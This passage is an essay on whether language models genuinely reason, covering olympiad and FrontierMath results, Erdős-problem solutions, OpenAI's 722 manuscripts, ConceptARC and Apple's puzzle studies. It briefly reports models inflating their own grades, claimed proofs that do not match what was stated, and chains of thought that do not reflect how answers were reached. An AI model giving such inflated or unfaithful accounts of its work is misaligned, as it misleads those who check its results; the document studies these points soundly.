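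The mathematician Terence Tao explained on Mastodon why such details matter. He asked readers to imagine an olympiad team whose leader may change the rules. The students get several days instead of four and a half hours. They work together, use textbooks and computers, and get hints when they are stuck. The leader submits only their best solutions, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who would not win bronze under the usual rules might win gold under these. Tao therefore warned against comparing AI systems with students, or with each other, without conditions fixed in advance.

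Some of his changes did not apply in July 2025, because both systems kept to the students' time limit. The one about choosing the best of many attempts is harder to rule out. Google said its system explored several solutions in parallel, and OpenAI disclosed little about its method. This makes the medal a poor measure of how the systems compare with a gifted teenager. The medal is more informative about whether they can solve new problems, because each had to recognise its good proofs without an answer key.

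Marcus was less dismissive than he had been in April. He called OpenAI's result genuinely impressive, but asked how the company had trained the model, how general its ability was and what each problem had cost. He also pointed out that the olympiad had not verified OpenAI's score. These were reasonable points, but they don't explain how a system that merely retrieves text could write five correct proofs of statements it had never seen.

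Both systems failed to solve the sixth problem, which most needed an unusual idea. This is what one would expect if they relied on familiar methods, but very few of the students solved it either. OpenAI's model gave no answer to it. Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, two members of the company's team, discussed this in an interview with Scientific American, which presented the missing answer as progress on AI's tendency to make things up. It was an improvement on the confident false proofs of March.

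### Are olympiad problems too narrow?

Critics could still reply that olympiad problems are unusual tasks. They are short, have known solutions and need only school-level topics, and decades of past papers provide practice material. Computers can also check answers in mathematics, which lets companies train models on it in a way they cannot for most work.

The first half of this objection is right, and the olympiad result alone is weak evidence about ability outside such contests. The second half is less convincing for proofs than for numerical answers. When Petrov and colleagues asked o3-mini to mark the olympiad solutions, it gave its own work an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave the same work 0.9. Another model, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. If checking a proof were easy to automate, these models should have marked more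 accurately. OpenAI and Google had either found a better way to grade proofs during training or trained models whose skill carried over from problems that were easier to check.

Harder mathematics can test whether the ability is limited to contests. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%.

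This benchmark has its own contamination problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 hardest questions used in testing. Epoch withholds the other 20, so outsiders can compare a model's results on the two groups. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 in each of two runs, eight different problems in all. Scores have risen a great deal since then. By October 2026, OpenAI said it was testing models on open problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

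FrontierMath still requires checkable answers, while First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, requires proofs. Contributors took the problems from their own work and had solved them, but had never published or posted the proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at the first ten in February. In a second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the 39 resulting papers to thirty expert referees, who did not know which system had written each one. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

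That figure combines the results of four systems, so no single system may have solved all seven. The referees could also pass a paper that needed revision. With those reservations, First Proof is good evidence against the claim that the olympiad success depended on contest-style problems or automatic checking. It doesn't show that the ability extends beyond mathematics to fields where a claim may have no proof.

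### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorized the solution to an unsolved problem, but it is hard to know which problems are unsolved. The clearest case in this dispute of retrieval being mistaken for reasoning came in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had missed. On his site, "open" meant that he knew of no solution.

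By the following summer, AI systems had produced new solutions as well. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In August it followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

Tao remained concerned about how researchers had obtained such evidence. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and how much the solution draws on earlier literature. A list of solved problems is hard to interpret without knowing how many the model tried. Tao had made a similar complaint about the olympiad.

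Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to fix most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

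The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. This check removes any doubt about the proof itself, but writing in Lean adds a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the unit-distance disproof, which took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test.

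GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software settings, and it resolved three more:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
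| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

(Astra first disproved problem 1 during the official run. The researchers did not count it, because the solution turned out to exceed the budget at Astra's actual prices.)

Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, and resolved none. So it could solve some important open problems quite reliably, but it failed to solve most of them. The whole exercise cost more than $220,000.

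One example is Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in such a set of n numbers, and conjectured that it must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had got it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture. It proved that suitable sets exist with the largest number below any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

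Simple recall is a very poor explanation for this. The literature contained no disproof, and Erdős had expected the opposite answer. He and two colleagues had also guessed wrongly about problem 74. There is no obvious reason why a system that only continued its training text in the most likely way would have contradicted them. From his first reading of the repeated solutions, Bloom thinks that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. This too counts against recall, because one would expect a memorised proof to come out much the same each time.

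Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution to an open problem often combines known ideas in a new way, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, one that everyone had missed. An unsolved problem is therefore not necessarily a novel task, which requires a method missing from the training data. Much published human mathematics would not count as novel by that strict standard either.

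Bloom had changed his assessment by then. He had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI because many of the ones that models solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He still thinks this is true of many of them, but he and Adamczewski call the solutions to three famous problems, including the unit-distance conjecture, "a watershed moment in the ability of AI to conduct meaningful mathematical research". This is one of the better concessions in the dispute, because he says which earlier results his criticism still covers and which it does not.

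### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and what experts have checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that covered 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results that the company judged significant enough. If each group stood for one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate is uncertain, because the groups don't correspond exactly to problems and some of the results may be wrong.

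OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations.

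About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs. He has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would address part of Tao's complaint.

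The strongest support for OpenAI's release comes from the list of 68 problems that Bloom had drawn up before it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of them had solutions by 29 October, many of them published together in OpenAI's release. OpenAI could not have picked easy targets afterwards, because Bloom had already chosen the problems and Epoch had published exact statements of them in Lean. These solutions do not count towards any model's benchmark score, since OpenAI obtained them outside the test's budget and conditions.

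People still have to check whether the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the problem and whether the result matters. OpenAI's most famous claims have had problems on both counts. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result will probably stand, but the paper needs more scrutiny than one would expect for a proof checked in Lean.

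OpenAI's claim of 26 October that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is weaker than it sounded. Proving existence is part of another $1 million problem. After the Lean code appeared in November, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the code proves only a weak form of existence that the problem's official description explicitly excludes. The proof can be free of logical errors and still not solve that part of the problem.

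By the end of November 2026, computers had checked proofs of many new results, including important ones, but mathematicians had properly understood few of them. The verified solutions to Bloom's problems refute the crudest version of the contamination argument, that models only repeat solutions they have seen. The models may still have recalled most of the techniques they used, and nobody has yet measured how much of each proof consists of new ideas.

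None of the three tests rules out that a model could have drawn on unpublished work. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, and that the company denies this. OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind the October manuscripts, so outsiders also cannot check how much human guidance those results received.

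## The argument that right answers came from the wrong process

A right answer, even to a new problem, doesn't show how a model found it. In one puzzle, coloured shapes overlap and the solver has to pick the one at the bottom. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed dividing the number of visible cells of each colour by the area of the smallest rectangle around them, then choosing the colour with the lowest result. This works on the puzzle's grids because the upper shapes hide part of the bottom one. It could easily fail if a thin ring lay on top, since a ring also fills little of its rectangle.

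Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Critics who accepted the new scores could still argue that the models had the performance without the competence. This claim about mechanism has consequences for behaviour. The density rule is a poor substitute for understanding "bottom" because it would give wrong answers on some grids. If a process gave the right answer on every grid anyone could draw, it would be hard to say what was wrong with it.

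### Mitchell's reply to o3

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, had already created a test suited to this question with her colleagues in 2023. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in Chollet's format that use simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell et al., 2023) reported that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and the best AI systems.

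The day after OpenAI announced o3, Melanie Mitchell published *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* in her newsletter. She called o3's performance on ARC "quite amazing". She had earlier written on Bluesky that solving the ARC puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose, but she now thought the term was wrong, because a trained network determines the text of each attempt. She preferred "heuristic search", meaning a search with an informed but imperfect guide.

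She did not withdraw her complaint about the amount of computation. ARC had appealed to her because a solver was supposed to need only a few examples of each rule, little or no practice on the format, and modest computing power. The 2024 contest winners had already disappointed her by relying on extra training data and many candidate answers.

Her main question was whether o3 had learned concepts it could use in other situations. She gave the example of a network that Google DeepMind had trained to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. The network scored very highly, but it did much worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action suited each arrangement of pixels without learning general concepts such as a paddle or a ball.

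Mitchell asked for tests that vary a puzzle, vary the idea behind it, and carry the idea into a different domain. She also wanted more than 100 hidden puzzles, limits on cost, and studies of how well the systems could explain their solutions. This was useful because it named evidence that could have counted against her view, and her group then collected some of it.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

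In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, senior author Mitchell and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC problems to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models saw the grids either as digits or as images, and had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words for each problem. The researchers compared these rules with ones that people, shown only images, had written for an earlier study.

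The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules used the idea the designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the examples but used something else, and wrong rules did not fit the examples. Four members of the team independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

In one problem, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. A person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong output on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

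The table shows which rules accompanied right answers when the models could also run Python code:

| Solver and format | Right answers | With intended rule | With unintended rule | With wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
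| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 got slightly more answers right than people did, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. So a score based on answers alone overstates how often the models found the intended rule, though not enormously, since nearly three-quarters of o3's right answers came with it.

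With images the error ran the other way. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of all the problems but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of the grid or misplaced an object, so they could describe what to do and still fail to do it. A critic who judged them by their grids alone would have underestimated them. (The percentages for Claude's and Gemini's right answers with images mean little, because they rest on about 30 grids each.)

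### How much the stated rules can prove

The 7% figure for people is the least reliable in the comparison, because almost a fifth of their right answers came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had come from unintended or wrong rules, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and leaving those answers out gives only 9%, but the gap between people and o3 could be much smaller than it looks.

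The models also received the problems in a different format from people, as digits. A solver that receives digits is more likely to notice that one is larger than another, and people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging other researchers' claims that high scores on this same text format show models reasoning with humanlike abstractions. The reply is fair, but it limits what the study can show about differences between people and models in general.

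The researchers then checked whether models depend on the digits. They replaced each digit in the public ARC puzzles with a symbol such as "&" or "@" and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version. On ARC-AGI-1, its scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. Since the choice of characters should make no difference, the researchers concluded that the model had come to rely too heavily on the usual format. They are probably right, and Kambhampati's group found something similar when it disguised the names in planning problems. Still, GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its ability did not depend on familiar digits.

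Finding an unintended rule can also take a lot of reasoning. In a problem where the solver had to extract one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a procedure that removes the background colour, finds the shortest repeating unit in each row, trims the rows to a common width and then does the same vertically. No person would describe the puzzle that way, but o3 seems to have built the procedure for the task, which is close to Chollet's stricter definition of reasoning. The ConceptARC study is therefore evidence about how humanlike the models' abstractions are, but much weaker evidence for the older claim that the models only retrieve.

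The stated rules may also not describe how the models reached their answers. The researchers found that the rule matched the output grid in more than 90% of the cases they checked, whether the grid was right or wrong, but a model that produced the grid some other way and then wrote a rule to fit it would also pass this check. The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 of the problems three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of them.

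In later writing, Mitchell and her co-authors concede that the best models match or exceed people's accuracy on text versions of these problems. They also say that using an unintended rule is not an error, and that reasoning unlike a person's can be an advantage, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. They still want evaluations to measure more than accuracy, because they think a model that shares human abstractions will generalise better and be easier for people to understand.

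Mitchell suspects more broadly that models accumulate huge "bags of heuristics", or problem-solving shortcuts, instead of efficient mental models of a situation, according to a press article republished by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) describes tools that are excellent at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones, whereas in people, she notes, one skill often predicts related skills. This version of her view implies that success on one puzzle poorly predicts success on the next, which later tests can check. It no longer implies that models are bad at abstract puzzles.

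### Apple's puzzles and the reported collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple looked for evidence of the wrong process by gradually increasing the size of four kinds of puzzle: moving disks between pegs, swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river. They compared reasoning models with similar models that do not write long chains of thought, for example DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek's V3.

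In "The Illusion of Thinking", ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest. The researchers concluded that reasoning models only delay the collapse and eventually run into "the same fundamental limitations" as the others.

The paper's title overstates these results. In the middle range, the models that wrote out their working solved puzzles that the other models could not, so whatever they were doing there was useful. The remaining question is what the collapse at larger sizes shows.

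The disk puzzle, called the Tower of Hanoi, makes this easier to see. It has three pegs, with all the disks stacked on one of them in order of size. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to another peg. With three disks and pegs A, B and C, the shortest solution is:

1. Small disk from A to C
2. Medium disk from A to B
3. Small disk from C to B
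4. Large disk from A to C
5. Small disk from B to A
6. Medium disk from B to C
7. Small disk from A to C

The same method works for any number of disks. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer but adds no new idea.

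The next table adds two invented but reasonable assumptions, that a model needs 10 tokens to write a move and that it gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

At 15 disks, the Tower of Hanoi solution is longer than leading models of mid-2025 could normally write in one response, so failure at that size is not evidence about their reasoning. The 10-disk solution would have fitted comfortably, so output limits do not adequately explain failure there. But a test that counts only perfect answers will show a steep collapse even if the model's error rate per move is low and stays the same at every size. The collapse shows that models execute long procedures unreliably, not that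 they lack the procedure or stop reasoning at some point.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of Thinking* reports a finding that seems to answer the objection about length. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought until they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed, then wrote shorter ones, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues described this as a decline in reasoning effort.

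*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that a model may cut its answer short because it has some awareness of its own limits and can tell that the full list of moves won't fit. This is plausible for 15 disks but less convincing for puzzles whose complete solution would fit easily.

Kambhampati and colleagues give a different reason for caution in their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They criticise researchers who treat the length of the intermediate text as a measure of how hard a model is thinking. If they are right, a shorter chain of thought doesn't necessarily mean less effort. That would greatly weaken one of the most quoted findings from Apple's researchers, who also criticise the models' reasoning process.

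The river-crossing puzzle had a plainer fault, which was that some versions had no solution. Several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and one member of each pair may not be with anyone else's partner unless their own partner is there. Mathematicians have long known that a boat with three seats can carry at most five such pairs across. Apple's test included larger groups with the same boat, and the automatic checker counted every answer for them as a failure, so Apple's scores on these instances are worthless. Kambhampati's group had also given o1 impossible problems, but it did so deliberately and gave the model credit for noticing that they were impossible.

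The *Comment* also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. The Tower of Hanoi with five disks takes 31 moves, and each one follows from a simple rule. The river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat takes only 11 crossings, but the solver has to look ahead because most tempting choices lead to a dead end. A model could therefore fail on the shorter puzzle and succeed on the longer one without being inconsistent.

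The proposed remedy is to accept other forms of answer, so that a test can "distinguish reasoning from typing". Listing the moves mostly tests care. A model might instead write a short program that prints them for any number of disks, which would remove the output limit and most of the slips. But that program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so writing it would mostly test recall. To find out whether a model can work out a procedure, researchers would need a puzzle that requires an unfamiliar procedure.

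### How Marcus used the paper

Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether the Apple paper was "a knockout blow for LLMs", then collected and answered seven replies to it. One was that the paper was not news because everyone already knew these models generalise poorly. In his answer, which Willison quotes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus agreed, said he had been telling people so for almost thirty years, and asked why anyone still thought such models were "the royal road to AGI".

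In his earlier post, he also answered those who point out that most people would make mistakes in a thousand-move puzzle. He wanted an AGI that would combine human strengths with those of machines, and he was not interested in one "that can't do arithmetic". By that standard, human mistakes don't excuse a model's, because an ordinary computer program solves the Tower of Hanoi without errors.

It is reasonable to demand reliability from a system that will run important infrastructure. But this demand shifts the question from whether the models reason to whether they are reliable enough to count as AGI. A mathematician who makes one mistake in every thousand lines of algebra is less reliable than a calculator but is still reasoning.

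Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the paper had received far more attention than it deserved. He saw it as another trick question, with puzzles that grow until models run out of output tokens, and he cared only about what the models could usefully do. Marcus replied that their usefulness did not stop him from addressing "misguided claims of imminent AGI".

Later planning results cast doubt on Apple's use of the word "fundamental". One of Apple's four puzzles was rearranging blocks. Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much larger block problems, without tools, and the best ones wrote valid plans of several hundred steps. Those models probably also fail once the problems get large enough. But the limit moved this far in about a year, which suggests that it reflects the reliability of particular models more than a boundary of the whole approach.

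### Training on meaningless working

The ConceptARC study and Apple's puzzles do not show whether a model's chain of thought has anything to do with its answer. Kambhampati's group tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes.

Each training example contained a maze, the working of a search program called A*, and the correct path. A* keeps a list of squares that it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

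f = g + h

where g is the length of the path so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. The working records each square that the program adds to its list or takes off it. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could write a program to check a model's working line by line, which is impossible for ordinary prose.

Models trained on correct working sometimes wrote invalid working but still gave a correct path. The researchers then trained models on mismatched examples, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as the ones trained on correct working, and did better in some tests on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

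The text that the second group of models wrote cannot have been an account of how they found the path, since it described a different maze. This result is a reason to doubt that a chain of thought is a transcript of a model's thinking. In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues make the same point about DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment", a passage where the model appears to notice a mistake and change course. They also note that commercial models usually show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which puts readers a further step away from what the network computed.

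The maze experiment shows that the text is not a faithful record of how the model found the paths, but it doesn't show that the model did nothing that deserves the name of reasoning. The mazes were new and the paths were correct, so the network must have worked them out somehow, whether in its hidden layers or by using the meaningless text in a way that nobody can read.

The experiment's results may also have little bearing on the models in the news. Its small models learned to imitate intermediate steps that the researchers supplied, whereas a model like DeepSeek-R1 learned by reinforcement. Such a model's text is therefore more likely to help it reach an answer, even if the text doesn't accurately describe how it did so.

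Other experiments suggest that intermediate text often does carry part of the calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that accuracy hardly changed when researchers removed everything from the working except numbers and symbols. They then trained models to replace each intermediate number with a single special token that has no meaning in English. The models did better with these tokens than with normal working when multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another kind of problem in which the stored numbers were larger.

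On this account, the words "the groups number" in Patel's problem about the class of 30 students could be left out, while 6, 10, 3 and 19 work like the variables in a program. *State over Tokens* (2025) generalises the idea, treating the text written so far as the stored state of an unfinished calculation. It distinguishes the tokens' role in the calculation from what a reader takes them to mean in English, and argues that the English reading can mislead even when the calculation depends on the tokens.

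GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness let it keep its hidden reasoning. This is consistent with that account, although other features of the harness may also have helped.

### Tests of stated rules and looks inside models

A test of a model's reasoning process has to distinguish between grasping a rule and finding a substitute for it. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tried to do this by asking models to use the same rule in several ways. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

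GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the normal way. Gemini passed all five extra tests on about 58% of them and Claude on about 38%. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 solved only 63% in the normal way but matched Claude on the extra tests. So models can differ in ways that ordinary scores don't show, as Mitchell had suspected.

However, much of the fall comes from requiring a solver to pass every test. A solver with an independent 90% chance on each of five tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. To address this, the researchers used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Asking it five different questions about a puzzle exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for asking the same type of question five times. The difference is probably real but small. Most of these failures look like general unreliability,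 which any repeated test would find, rather than a result of changing the question.

The study also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another question about the same puzzle wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed here, because a correct program will disagree with nearly any wrong answer. The fact that models make such mistakes at all is more telling, although the model answered each question in a separate conversation and never saw the program it had written.

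On 50 new puzzles the team made, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the team didn't measure how often people would pass all five, though it confirmed that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the normal way. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. Mitchell's case would be much stronger if ordinary people did well on the same tests.

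Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested answers more strictly and also examined the models' internals. They generated 1,600 new puzzles in the ConceptARC style, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. Someone who understands a simple rule should apply it to the tenth grid about as well as to the first, so the model had either found a rule that works only sometimes or failed to carry out a good one.

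The researchers then examined the numbers inside the network just after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared the numbers for one puzzle with those for two others, one with the same kind of operation (such as recolouring, removing or moving objects) and one with a different operation, to see which was closer. By chance, the matching puzzle would be closer 50% of the time. In Qwen3.5-27B's early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. By layer 39 the operation mattered most, and the matching puzzle was closer 73.4% of the time.

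Visual similarity between the grids does not fully explain this. When the researchers compared only puzzles with similar visual features, the figure was still 71.6%, while a comparison based on visual features alone reached about 60%. The network had evidently picked up something more general than the appearance of the grids, which counts against the idea that such models match only surface patterns. But concepts like "inside and outside" organised the puzzles less strongly, at 64.5%, which fits Mitchell's view better.

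Mondorf and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. A model could represent the operation clearly and still get its answer some other way. They propose altering the model's internal numbers to push one puzzle's representation towards the cluster for another operation. If the model then moved objects it would otherwise have recoloured, the representation would be part of how it solves the puzzle. If the answer stayed the same, the clusters might be a by-product. For now outsiders can run this experiment only on open models like Qwen, because OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their leading models secret.

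## Critics who kept their conclusion: Marcus, LeCun and Bender

Mitchell and Kambhampati each gave up part of what they had claimed as the results came in, but Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Emily Bender have kept their main conclusions. Their views differ, although people often cite them together. Marcus thinks that neural networks need explicit symbols, LeCun that they need to learn how the physical world works, and Bender that a text predictor has no access to meaning. Marcus and LeCun also disagree about the remedy. Marcus has promoted neurosymbolic approaches for years, while Scientific American reports that LeCun has called them "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

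### Marcus on rules and training examples

Marcus's objection goes back to at least 1998, when he argued that neural networks fail to extend universal rules beyond the range of their training examples. A universal rule is one that holds for every item, such as "the output is the same as the input".

A very small network illustrates the problem. Suppose it has to learn to copy four-digit binary numbers, and every training example ends in 0. A common learning rule adjusts the connection between an input and an output by

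change = learning rate × (target − output) × input

The last input is always 0 during training, so training never changes the weight of the connection from the last input to the last output. The network also learns to keep the last output at 0, because that is correct for every training example. Given 1011, it will probably answer 1010. A program containing a variable ("for any x, output x") would get every number right.

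A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so it need not make this particular mistake. Marcus thinks the general weakness remains. In August 2025, in a passage reposted on the blog Floor Sweepings (2025), he wrote that a team at Arizona State University had found it in the latest models, despite "every gadget invented since 1998". In April 2025, in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, he had called language models "regurgitation-with-minor-changes machines". He wrote that they do well when a prompt is close to many training examples and often fail when it differs subtly. One of his examples was an addition test on which o3 got only about 87% right.

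Anyone can test this by changing problems slightly. Marcus published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, but later models answered many of them correctly. Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, said that later versions soon fixed most of the flaws. In December 2024, journalist Casey Newton's Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* reported that GPT-4 had answered all of Marcus's old prompts correctly. Marcus told Newton that companies train models on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models still miss slight variations.

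That was a fair reply about GPT-4, whose planning scores collapsed when Kambhampati's group changed the names. It is much harder to defend for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did almost as well on Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems when random strings replaced the names. Marcus could still say that these problems resemble something in the training data. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so "beyond the training data" can come to mean "wherever the model fails", which would make the claim impossible to disprove.

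### Does running Python make a model a hybrid?

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which Belle and Marcus describe in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* as the integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He was already recommending it in July 2024, two months before o1, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024). AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind systems that join neural networks to software for formal mathematics, had just scored a combined 28 of 42 points at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold.

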